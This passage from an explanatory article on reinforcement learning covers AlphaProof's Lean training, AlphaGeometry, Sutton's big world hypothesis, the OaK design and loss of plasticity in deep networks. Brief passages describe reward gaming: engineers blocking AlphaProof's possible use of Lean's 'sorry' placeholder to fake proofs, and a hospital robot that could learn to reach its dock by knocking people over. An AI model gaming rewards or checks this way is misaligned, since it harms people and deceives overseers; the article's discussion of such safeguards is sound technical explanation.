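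A network could also get locked in, whatever its developers want. In a variant of the ten-step task, the prior is right half the time on nine steps but gives the right option on the tenth a probability of one in a million, because everyone who wrote the training text misunderstood that step. The agent then succeeds once in 512 million attempts, compared with once in 51,200 if it chose at random on the tenth step. More RL, the usual remedy, could make things worse if a familiar but inferior solution also earns some reward, because each success with that solution makes the agent more likely to repeat it and less likely to try anything else. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured is a mild case of this.

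No published experiment cleanly shows whether starting from human data helps reinforcement learning or limits how good the system can eventually get. In the AlphaStar comparison, human data helped in StarCraft II, but the amount of practice was limited. AlphaGo Zero beat a version that started from human games, but DeepMind had also changed the design. A proper test would train two copies of one network with the same RL algorithm in the same environment, one starting from human data and the other from random weights, with the same total computation for each, including pretraining. The pretrained copy would almost certainly lead at first, so researchers would have to train both until they stopped improving. Human data would have been a limitation if the untrained copy passed the pretrained one and the pretrained one stayed stuck, and helpful or at worst harmless if the untrained copy never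 passed it.

A third copy would be useful, pretrained on data with a deliberate mistake, such as chess games in which every player avoids a strong opening move. The time RL took to discover the move would measure how hard an inherited error is to unlearn. Researchers could also repeat the comparison with ten and then a hundred times the computation. Sutton's claim is about the long run, so it could still be right even if the pretrained copy won every test at today's scale. If the untrained copy took the lead when given more computation, that would be evidence for Sutton even before anyone built the system he has in mind.

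Such a test needs a task that both copies can begin to learn, such as playing a game or controlling a simulated robot. Conversation doesn't qualify, so the comparison is hardest to run where language models are most useful.

Ineffable Intelligence plans to train systems on a large scale without first pretraining them on human text. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that it has been hiring from DeepMind and InstaDeep, among others. If the company succeeds, it will have shown that human text isn't necessary, but not that starting with it would have been worse. That may not matter to Silver. Harris reports that he told an audience in Heidelberg in 2025 that supplying what people already know "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how a system can learn to solve problems for itself. That is a good scientific reason to leave out human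 text, even if a laboratory that wanted results quickly would use it.

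## AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry: human data combined with self-generated proofs

Silver's theorem prover, AlphaProof, learned first from human code, mathematics and proofs, and then from proofs it found itself, so both sides of the argument can cite it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which Silver co-wrote, gives enough detail to separate what people supplied from what the program generated.

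### Lean and its checker

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A user states a theorem as code and proves it with tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. Lean turns the tactics into a complete proof, and its core program, the kernel, checks every step.

One of AlphaProof's shortest proofs solves a problem from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The problem gives four numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

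(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ < 1

AlphaProof needed two tactics. The first uses a theorem about averages to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The theorem comes from Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written mathematics. The second tactic finishes the proof by calling a human-written program for proving inequalities, with a few expressions as hints. Lean would have rejected either step if it had been invalid.

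This makes Lean an unusually good source of reward. A human rater may accept a persuasive proof that has a gap, but Lean's kernel will reject it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on AI and mathematics, calls Lean's compiler an "incorruptible referee". The engineers still had to close some loopholes. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so AlphaProof's software rejects any tactic that does this. A final check confirms that each finished proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

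AlphaProof gets a reward of −1 for every tactic and stops when Lean accepts the proof, so its value function estimates how many tactics are left. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. If one part needs three more tactics and the other five, the value is −5 instead of −8, which encourages the program to split problems evenly.

### What people supplied

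Hubert and colleagues first trained a network of 3 billion weights to predict about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, in roughly 50 passes. They excluded Lean code, partly to keep formal proofs of the test problems out of the training data. They then fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 steps from the human proofs in Mathlib. Each example paired the state of a proof with the tactic a person had used there, so this stage was behaviour cloning. Fine-tuning also gave the network its first estimates of how many steps a proof still needed.

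RL needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. They started with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. Gemini then turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, writing several versions of each problem.

Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 sample IMO problems, the final translator was right on its first attempt 60% of the time. But a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and AlphaProof can learn by proving or disproving it. For example, if the translator leaves out the condition that n is positive, the statement may become false, and AlphaProof can practice finding a counterexample.

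### Learning from its own proofs

AlphaProof searches for proofs much as AlphaZero searches for moves. In chess the rules determine the legal moves, but a tactic can be almost any line of text. The network therefore suggests six tactics at a time, and the program tries them in Lean and discards those that fail. When a goal splits into parts, the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest, because the proof needs all of them. AlphaProof has no opponent, so it never has to commit to a step and can keep extending the same search until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

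During training, half of the attempts aimed to prove a statement and half to disprove it. The program favoured problems that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and allowed longer searches after failures. The network learned to predict the tactics in its successful proofs and disproofs. It learned nothing from failed attempts, so it too needed some early successes. Human-written proof steps from Mathlib made up 10% of the training examples throughout this stage.

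The researchers tested AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems, which experts had translated into Lean. It solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one TPU, a Google AI processor, and 43.7% with 12 hours.

### Training on variants of a single problem

When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can train further on variants of it. Gemini writes these variants, such as special cases, generalisations and intermediate results that might help, using 791 examples as a guide. It then writes variants of the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, which produces hundreds of thousands of Lean statements related to one problem. A copy of the main network trains on them with RL and keeps retrying the original problem until it finds a proof.

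With an average of 500 TPU-days per problem, this raised the solve rate on the IMO problems to 58.3%. On 189 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, it raised the rate to 56.1%, from 39.4% with 12 hours of search.

It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from changing the weights, because 500 TPU-days of extra training on each problem is a thousand times as much computation as 12 TPU-hours of search. Increasing the search from two minutes to 12 hours had added about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a further thousandfold increase would have added about 12 points on the IMO problems and 13 or 14 on the Putnam, compared with the 15 and 17 that the extra training added. Search usually brings diminishing returns, so the extra training was probably the better use of the processors, but the paper doesn't compare the two with equal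 computation. For all 258 IMO problems, the extra training amounts to about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the whole of the main RL stage.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind entered AlphaProof for the 2024 IMO together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated 500 possible answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to rule out the wrong ones. It disproved at least 98% of them on Problems 1 and 2, within ten minutes each, but only 7% on Problem 6.

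AlphaProof solved three problems after two or three days of extra training on each, whereas the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. One of the three was the sixth problem, the hardest of the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved one more problem, and together the programs scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score and one point short of gold.

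### A hundred thousand proofs and a hundred million

Silver and Sutton compared a hundred thousand human proofs with a hundred million generated ones, but the figures in the *Nature* paper are counts of different things.

| Stage | Source of the material | Amount | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Public code and mathematics | 300 billion tokens | Not stated |
| Fine-tuning | Human proofs in Mathlib | 300,000 proof steps | About 10 TPU-days |
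| Translation into Lean | A million problems in ordinary language | 80 million statements | About 100,000 TPU-days |
| Main RL | AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs | A store of 60 million proof steps | About 80,000 TPU-days |
| Training on variants | Mostly variants written by Gemini | Hundreds of thousands per problem | Up to 500 TPU-days per problem |

A hundred thousand human proofs could easily contain 300,000 steps. The paper gives no total for the proofs AlphaProof found, but a hundred million is plausible if that figure includes disproofs and repeated proofs of the same statement. So Silver and Sutton's summary seems fair as a comparison of formal proofs alone.

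But it leaves out most of what people contributed, including the pretraining text, the million problems that supplied the practice material, and Gemini, which had learned from human text. AlphaProof could also cite the theorems in Mathlib and call automated tactics that people had written, as it did in the two-line proof. A reader who saw only the two figures might think human data made up a thousandth of the material.

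Hubert and colleagues call pretraining "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller set of formal proofs. They don't report a version of AlphaProof without pretraining, or one without the human proofs, so their results don't show how much either contributed.

### Theorems from random diagrams

AlphaGeometry comes much closer to learning without human examples. Trinh, Wu and colleagues trained its language model from random weights on theorems and proofs that a program had generated (*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, 2024).

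The program first draws a random diagram, using constructions such as taking the midpoint of two points. A deduction engine then applies rules of geometry and algebra until it can find no new facts. For each fact, the program works backwards to find the smallest part of the diagram needed to prove it.

Suppose the diagram contains a triangle ABC. The altitudes from B and C meet the opposite sides at D and E, and cross at H. The engine may find that AH is perpendicular to BC, with a proof that uses D and E. But the theorem can be stated without those two points, so the program treats them as something the prover has to add, a step that a person solving the problem would call an auxiliary construction.

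The program used nearly a billion random starting points to produce 100 million different theorems with proofs. About 9 million of the proofs used an auxiliary construction. The language model learned to write these proofs by predicting the next token.

AlphaGeometry first runs the engine on a new problem. If the engine gets stuck, the language model suggests another point and the engine tries again. In a triangle where AB = AC, for instance, the engine may be unable to show that the angles at B and C are equal. Once the model adds D, the midpoint of BC, the engine can compare triangles ABD and ACD, whose corresponding sides are equal.

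AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 IMO problems, close to the average gold medallist's 25.9. Its symbolic deduction engine solved 14 alone, and 18 when it used rules that people had written for adding points to the diagram. It solved 15 when GPT-4, a language model trained on human text, suggested the points.

Later work raises doubts about how much the language model contributed. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) came within four problems of AlphaGeometry's score using purely symbolic methods. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random solved 25 of the 30 problems, and that hand-written rules solved 28. A faster engine can check more guesses, so these results may not fairly compare the ways of choosing points. Even so, the engine, whose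 rules came from people, probably accounts for much of AlphaGeometry's score.

### AlphaGeometry 2 and a test of pretraining

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with a much faster engine, about 300 million synthetic theorems and several searches that share the facts they prove. This version solved 42 of 50 IMO problems from 2000 to 2024 (84%), compared with 54% for the first version. The average gold medallist would have solved 40.9.

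Its use of language models shows the value of an exact check. Of the 50 problems, 26 needed an auxiliary construction. The system solved two of these when a model gave only its most likely suggestion, with no wider search, and nine when a model gave 32 varied suggestions at a temperature of 1. The geometry engine can reject 31 bad suggestions and use the one that works. Variety is therefore more useful here than in the chess experiments on imitation, where a low temperature helped because the model had to commit to one move.

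The researchers also ran a small version of the experiment needed to test the starting-point claim. They trained two models, each with 3.3 billion weights, on their synthetic theorems. One was a Gemini model already trained on human mathematics, and the other started from random weights. The pretrained model predicted better at first, but the gap had closed after 200 billion tokens, and the two did equally well on the IMO problems. Their suggestions differed slightly, though, and a search using several kinds of model solved more problems than a search using only one kind.

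On this task, pretraining on human mathematics gave the model a head start and didn't hold it back. But both models learned from correct proofs, while the dispute with Sutton is about learning from rewards. A randomly initialized network can start learning from a correct proof immediately, so the experiment removed the main difficulty that pretraining is supposed to solve.

Neither version of AlphaGeometry used RL, though Chervonyi and colleagues suggest it as a way to solve the remaining problems. The theorem generator doesn't change as the model improves, and Silver and Sutton predict that agents will quickly outgrow any such fixed source of data. The first version's results show some sign of this, since it solved 21 problems with a fifth of its training data and only 25 with all of it.

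### Gold-medal scores in ordinary prose

A year after AlphaProof's silver-medal result, language models reached the gold-medal standard without Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, scoring 35 out of 42 points. The general reasoning model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, and OpenAI had former medallists mark them. Gemini Deep Think got the same score, and the IMO certified Google's result.

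These models didn't need experts to translate the problems or days of extra training on each one. Their success is evidence against the idea that an AI system needs a formal language to write reliable proofs at this level. It is weaker evidence about the roles of experience and imitation, because we can't tell from a score how much a model learned from human proofs and how much from rewards.

Lean has since become a tool for language models as well as a training ground. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two newer agents, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam in Lean, while a third, Seed-Prover 1.5, proved 11. In other cases a model first writes a proof in prose. Aletheia, an agent based on Gemini Deep Think, solved a problem that Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed in 1980, and *LeanMarathon* (2026)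 describes how another system translated the proof into Lean to confirm it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude took eleven days to finish a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a mathematician had begun in 2024.

### What depends on the checker

AlphaProof is strong evidence for the data claim in formal mathematics. Its main RL stage used 8,000 times as much computation as fine-tuning on human proofs, and its results improved steadily as it learned from proofs it had generated itself. It supports the ceiling claim less strongly. RL improved the network well beyond what it had learned from 300,000 steps of human proofs, but a much larger collection of human proofs might also have improved it, and people can also achieve a silver-medal score.

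This evidence counts against the starting-point claim. Silver's team began with human text even though they had a perfect reward, and the pretrained geometry model ended up performing about as well as the one that started from random weights. AlphaProof's extra training gives some support to the online-learning claim, since the network's weights change while it works on a problem. But each round of this training starts from the same general network, so AlphaProof doesn't accumulate knowledge from one round to the next, as Sutton's agent would.

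All of this learning relied on a checker that could evaluate millions of attempts without error. A medical agent would have no such checker, because patients might recover for reasons unrelated to treatment or suffer side effects years later.

Even in mathematics, a perfect checker doesn't guarantee success. With the extra training, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO number theory problems but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, although Lean checks both equally well. Combinatorics may be harder for it, but Gemini also translated only a third of the sample combinatorics problems correctly, compared with about three-quarters in number theory, so AlphaProof may have had fewer good problems to practise on. Unsolved problems are harder still. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), one proof-search agent tried 353 of Erdős's in Lean and resolved nine. Hubert and colleagues add that research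 mathematics requires new concepts and a sense of which ones are interesting, and Lean cannot reward either.

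## Why an agent would keep learning after deployment, and the design proposed for it

Sutton wants an agent that, unlike AlphaProof, keeps what it learns from each problem and builds on it for as long as it runs. His main reason is an idea he and Javed call the big world hypothesis.

### A world larger than any agent

Javed presented the hypothesis in a talk at the University of Alberta in March 2023, and he and Sutton published a short paper on it the next year. According to the summary of the talk in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent in many problems, so the agent can't represent the best policy or value function. It has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on where in the world the agent is.

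Suppose an agent's world follows the curve y = x², for x between 0 and 10, but the agent can store only a straight line. The best single line for the whole range is y = 10x − 16.7, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 7.5. If the agent instead keeps refitting its line to the stretch of length 1 that it is in, the typical error falls a hundredfold, to about 0.075. The refitted line has a slope of 5 between x = 2 and x = 3, and a slope of 17 between x = 8 and x = 9. Although the curve never changes, the agent has to keep learning because it moves around and can't store the whole curve.

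Sutton used the same idea when Patel asked how an AI could learn everything a new employee learns. People become useful at a job, he said, by encountering their own part of the world, including what their particular colleagues like "as opposed to what average people like". He thinks the world is too big for what he sees as the dream behind language models, which is to teach an agent everything before deployment so that it never has to learn afterwards.

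More computing power may not be enough for an agent to model the world fully. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates Javed and Sutton's argument that the world grows more complex as agents gain computing power, because better sensors bring in more detail and the other agents in the world have better computers too. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the two largest AI systems in the world could never fully model each other, because they would be equally complex.

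*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) expresses the idea mathematically by treating the agent as part of its environment. In the usual RL set-up the two are separate, so an engineer could in principle enlarge the agent until it outgrew the environment. One of the paper's examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns on this grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of cells could in principle be an agent. The rest of the grid would be its environment, which is infinite and therefore larger than any such agent.

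They then define a goal called interactivity. An agent scores well if its behaviour keeps getting more complex but stays predictable from its past experience. In their experiments, they measure how much continual learning reduces the agent's prediction error, compared with an agent that has stopped learning. Any agent that stops learning falls short of this goal, but that result depends partly on their choice of goal. An agent whose only goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees may soon have nothing left to learn. The definition also doesn't specify which part of the agent has to change. They suggest thinking of the agent's "internal state" as a network's weights, but a growing file of notes would fit the definition too.

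I think the size of the world proves less than Sutton wants it to.

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than any network could store, but AlphaGo Zero plays better than any person even though its weights no longer change. Its network is a good enough approximation, and search improves on it by examining the current position. Similarly, an agent that stored ten straight lines and picked one according to x would be as accurate as the agent that keeps refitting a single line. The argument for changing weights is therefore strongest where the agent is too small to store all the lines, or where it reaches a range of x that its training never covered.

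### Synthetic data and simulators

Huang asked Sutton and Javed whether developers could cover those missing stretches with synthetic data, which is training examples generated by a program. Sutton thinks any simulation is tiny compared with the real world, and he gave the interview itself as an example. He cared what the two investors were thinking, and no program could have generated that. A program also couldn't predict exactly how a particular robot's motors will wear.

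Javed was more concerned about who decides which synthetic data is good. Huang suggested that developers could see which data lowered the model's loss. Javed replied that people would still have to produce the data, and asked who would do it if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. *Absolute Zero* is a partial answer, because its model generated its own programming exercises and a computer checked them. But that works only where a computer can do the checking, so it wouldn't help much with Javed's echolocating drone.

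Huang's best counterexample was self-driving cars trained mostly in simulation. Javed answered that an agent should learn and repair its own simulator. This would have an advantage, because the agent could correct the simulator whenever a prediction failed, while people fix one only when they notice it is wrong. Sutton added that something unexpected will always happen once the car is on the road.

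That is surely true, but a car with fixed weights may still handle most surprises. OpenAI's robot hand could manipulate a real Rubik's cube after training in an imperfect simulation, though its designers had to know which properties of the simulated cubes to vary.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the more optimistic platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that as models grow, their internal representations converge on a shared picture of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. If so, a large enough learned simulator might come close to the rules that generate the real world, and an agent trained in it could work in the real world without further practice. However, the network in the planet experiments by Vafa and colleagues predicted orbits almost perfectly without finding Newton's law,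 which is a reason not to assume this. Even a perfect simulator of physics and human behaviour wouldn't show an agent which client it would work for. The agent would have to find that out on the job, though it might be able to do so without changing its weights.

### Fixed weights with a good memory

In the alternative Huang described to Javed, the weights hold the skills everybody needs, and the context holds what is particular to one user. The system saves notes when a conversation ends and puts the relevant ones into the next. Silver and Sutton's 2025 paper seems to allow for this, because its footnote counts adaptation in context as reinforcement learning. Sutton took a much stricter view when speaking to Sequoia Capital. He pointed out that a language model forms an enormous number of new concepts during training, all by changing its weights, and said, "You don't want that to happen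 just once."

Javed accepts context as part of the answer, but he thinks some changes also need new weights. His example is people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk at all, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. They replace something their brains had relied on for 20 years that is no longer true. It seems unlikely that anyone could do this just by reading a note that says "watch your feet", although the example doesn't show that a language model working in an office will need to relearn anything so basic.

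Some products already update their models' weights after release. According to Javed, the company behind the code editor Cursor collects data from many users of its autocomplete model, Tab, and then updates the model for all of them at once. He counts this as continual learning but thinks it is inefficient, because a programmer who wants to teach the model one specific thing has to compete with what 100,000 other people want to teach it. He would rather each person could teach their own copy.

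The most obvious weakness of context is its limited size. An agent that reads and writes 50 tokens a second would fill a context of one million tokens in under six hours, and would get through more than 170 million in six months of eight-hour working days. It therefore has to summarise. If it rewrote its summary every day and kept 95% of the useful details each time, less than 5% of the details from the first day would survive after 60 days. It could keep its original notes in files instead, but then it would have to find the right note among thousands, and often it wouldn't know that it needed to look.

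Notes have advantages too. The owner can read them, correct them, delete them or give them to a newer model, and adding a note about one client doesn't damage the agent's ability to write code. Weights are much harder to inspect. Sutton described a related danger to Patel when they discussed how copies of an agent might pool what they had learned. He warned that an agent that read another copy's knowledge directly into its own mind might take in something like a virus, which could change or even destroy it. He was talking about future AI systems, but the same worry applies to any agent whose weights change in response to what it encounters at work. Notes can also mislead an agent, but its owner can look for the bad ones.

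### Learning unfamiliar games without new weights

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how much a system can learn in an environment it has never seen. The player gets no instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do, work out what the goal might be, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the games as easy and even fun for people.

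The test also measures how efficiently a player learns, by comparing its number of actions with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best human player. The organisers changed it after they found a level where one unlucky early choice could make the best score impossible.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra got this score with the Standard harness, software that connects a model to the games and lets it carry forward notes it chooses. With another harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9% for $19,000.

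Neither harness changes the model's weights, so whatever Astra learned about a game was in its notes, saved reasoning or conversation. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% probably comes mostly from better memory, since the model was the same and the higher score came at a lower reasoning-effort setting. At least for short games, critics can no longer use this test, as they could have in March, to argue that models with fixed weights can't learn in unfamiliar surroundings.

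The rise from March to September came from newer models with new weights, but their developers changed those weights in training, before the models played the test games. Apparently training in advance can make a model better at learning in context, even if it can't teach the model everything it will need to know. This is a better defence of fixed weights than the dream Sutton attributes to language-model developers.

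Some of the agents also learn a model of the game and plan with it, which Sutton thinks hardly any system has done. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, an agent by Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati. Tycho keeps one growing conversation for each game and can ask a separate builder to write a program that models the game. It tests the program against what has happened so far and plans with it. Tycho's self-reported score is 100%, but this is on the public games, which developers can study beforehand, and ARC Prize has not verified it. Retrodict, an agent by Ryan Brown, has to show that a guessed rule explains the recorded history before it makes any more moves in the game.

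The Standard harness carries notes through one game, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can combine lessons from a hundred games, or that notes are enough for months of work. An employee may also wait weeks to learn whether a decision was right, and by then the rules may have changed. A direct test would give two copies of one model the same job for six months. Both would have the best available notes, but only one would update its weights. If that copy did clearly better in the last month, especially at skills that are hard to put into words, that would be good evidence for Sutton's online-learning claim.

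### How OaK would build its own abstractions

Sutton's proposed design is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a learned behaviour that lasts for many steps, and it consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop. The knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of following its options. *The Oak Architecture* describes a cycle in which the agent constructs features, sets itself a subproblem based on each one, learns an option that solves it, learns a model of that option, and plans with the model. All of these processes run continually and at the same time.

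A robot that carries medicine around a hospital might earn 30 points for each delivery, lose 20 points each time it bumps into somebody, and lose 1 point for every minute that passes. A feature is a signal that describes some aspect of the robot's situation. Without being told that charging docks matter, the robot might combine simpler signals from its camera and battery into a feature that is high when the robot is at a dock.

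If this feature ranks highly enough, the robot creates a subproblem of reaching a state where the feature is high. The subproblem keeps the ordinary rewards and adds a bonus for stopping in such a state. Suppose the bonus is 50. A route through a busy ward takes 5 minutes and has a 30% chance of bumping into someone, which is an expected penalty of 6, so the route is worth 50 − 5 − 6 = 39. A quiet corridor takes 8 minutes and is worth 50 − 8 = 42, so the robot learns an option that takes the corridor. Without the ordinary rewards, it might have learned to reach the dock by knocking people over.

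Next it learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way. From the pharmacy, the model predicts that the robot will end at the dock with a total reward of −8. This total excludes the bonus, which was used only to shape the option.

The robot can now plan in large steps. If it delivers some medicine at once, it earns 30 points and loses 6 for the time, but has a 50% chance of a flat battery, which would lose it another 40. That plan is worth 30 − 6 − 20 = 4 points on average. If it charges first, it loses 8 points going to the dock, 5 charging and 7 making the delivery from there, so that plan is worth 30 − 20 = 10. The second plan takes 20 minutes, or 12,000 actions at ten a second, but the robot has to make only three predictions, one for each step. DreamerV3, by comparison, simulated about 15 single actions at a time.

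An OaK agent also has to decide which of these pieces to keep. If an option's model never helps in planning, the agent eventually deletes the model, the option and the subproblem, and tries a different feature. It keeps the useful pieces and can build new features on them. Javed compared the results to the private vocabulary of elite athletes, who often have odd names, or none, for very specific movements.

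This would replace some of the human help in earlier systems. An OaK agent would have to find its own milestones, whereas researchers chose the 12 that led DreamerV3 to a diamond. It also looks like the hardest part of the design. A hospital contains countless possible features, such as the colour of the floor, and the agent may have to learn an option and a model for one before discovering that it is useless. Part of Sutton's answer is that an agent can learn about many options from the same stream of experience. For instance, the robot could learn something about reaching the dock while on its way to a ward.

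### The Alberta Plan and its missing parts

OaK is the eleventh of twelve steps in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a research programme that Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski expected to take five to ten years. In the early steps, a system learns continually from a stream of data, first with fixed features and then with features it finds for itself. The next steps cover prediction, control and planning. Step 8 is a complete agent that can plan only one action at a time, Step 10 adds options and their models, and Step 11 adds the feedback that determines what to keep. In the last step, an agent helps a person or another agent think and act more effectively.

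The plan's principle of "temporal uniformity" says that the agent's algorithms should treat every moment alike. There is no special training period, and if the agent learns or plans at all, it does so at every time step. Sutton and colleagues admit that breaking this rule may sometimes be better, and say it serves partly to limit the number of possible designs. Language models don't follow the rule, since they are trained in long stages and then stop learning.

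Sutton and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the plan. They call perception, which turns observations into a summary of the current situation, perhaps the least understood component. They think planning works well in simple cases, but that nobody knows how to do it generally with approximate models, long options and chance events. They consider learning policies and value functions the best understood part, but still want better methods for continual learning in nonlinear networks. Sutton has not demonstrated a complete OaK agent, so the design remains an argument about what an agent would need.

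In 2026 Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he and Javed had "a vision and inklings" of how to do all the steps in their plan. He said agents still lacked the ability to discover the right abstractions for their world, and deep networks still lacked the ability to keep learning. Sutton thinks Step 2, which includes continual learning, may be the most important step because it "unlocks everything else" by letting an agent keep its model of the world up to date. Javed called the inability to keep learning "absolutely an algorithmic gap", because updating a network on one new example at a time damages what it already knows. In experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues, larger deep linear networks kept adapting better than smaller ones, but deep nonlinear networks, the kind modern AI uses, struggled to keep adapting.

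## Whether deep networks can keep learning indefinitely

The damage Javed describes, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is called catastrophic forgetting. A network that keeps learning for a long time can also suffer loss of plasticity, a decline in its ability to learn anything new. Sutton's agent would have to avoid both problems.

A network trained on a series of tasks can forget old ones, and it can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new ones. Suppose a network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of houses with 90% accuracy, then trains only on stop signs and school buses. If its accuracy on cats and houses falls to 55%, barely better than guessing, it has forgotten. Now suppose training continues through 2,000 such pairs, and the network reaches only 75% on the last pair, where a new network would reach 90%. It has lost plasticity, which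 would be a problem even if it remembered every earlier pair perfectly.

### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, ran almost exactly this experiment in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose 1,000 classes make about half a million possible pairs. For each pair, they trained the network with 250 passes through 1,200 images, then tested it on 200 others. They kept the network's weights from one pair to the next, except those in the output layer, which they reset. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so falling scores would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

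The networks got up to 88% right on the early pairs, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear network, or worse. A linear network has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixel values. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a fall from 89% to 77%. Guessing would give 50%, so the network had lost about 30% of its advantage over chance. The researchers tried many designs and settings, which changed when the decline began but rarely prevented it.

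They also tested an 18-layer residual network, a more modern design, on the CIFAR-100 image set. They started with five classes and added five at a time until the network was training on all 100. The network kept training on the old classes too, so forgetting couldn't explain a poor result. At each stage they compared it with a network trained from random weights on the same classes. The earlier training helped up to about 40 classes and hurt after that. With all 100 classes, the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of the one trained from random weights.

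### The simulated ant

In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent controlled the eight joints of a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" and earned reward mainly for moving forwards. The agent learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that developers have also used to train language models on human feedback. Every 2 million steps, the researchers changed the friction of the floor. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

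The agent also failed when the floor stayed the same. It improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Researchers usually stop such experiments after about 3 million steps, so they would not see the collapse. Dohare and colleagues think the agent forgot a good way of walking and then couldn't relearn one. An RL agent's behaviour determines what it observes, so its data keep changing as it learns, even if its environment stays the same.

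### What goes wrong inside the network

Three things tend to happen as a network loses plasticity. First, units die. The hidden units in many networks output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Suppose a unit has one input between 0 and 1, a weight of 3 and a constant of −5. Then z is never above −2, so the output is always zero. A small change in the weight doesn't affect the output, so gradient descent doesn't change the weight and the unit stays dead. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently, and up to a quarter of the units died. With Adam, one of the most popular methods for adjusting weights, about 60% died.

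The weights also grow. Large weights can make the loss very steep in some directions and almost flat in others, so a step small enough for the steep directions makes hardly any progress in the flat ones.

Finally, the units become alike. If 100 units all respond to the same edge in a picture, they do little more than one unit could. The researchers measured this with the effective rank, which roughly counts the independent patterns of activity in a layer. A layer with four equally strong patterns has an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

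These changes may not fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse, even though the network was similar on all three measures to one trained without it.

### Continual backpropagation

A new network starts with small random weights, and ordinary training gradually uses up that variety. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding more. After each ordinary update of the weights, it does the following in every hidden layer:

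1. It updates each unit's usefulness score, u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights w.
2. It adds 1 to each unit's age and sets aside the units that are still younger than a chosen threshold.
3. It multiplies the number of remaining units by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a running total. When the total passes 1, it picks the remaining unit with the lowest score and subtracts 1 from the total.
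4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights, score and age to zero.

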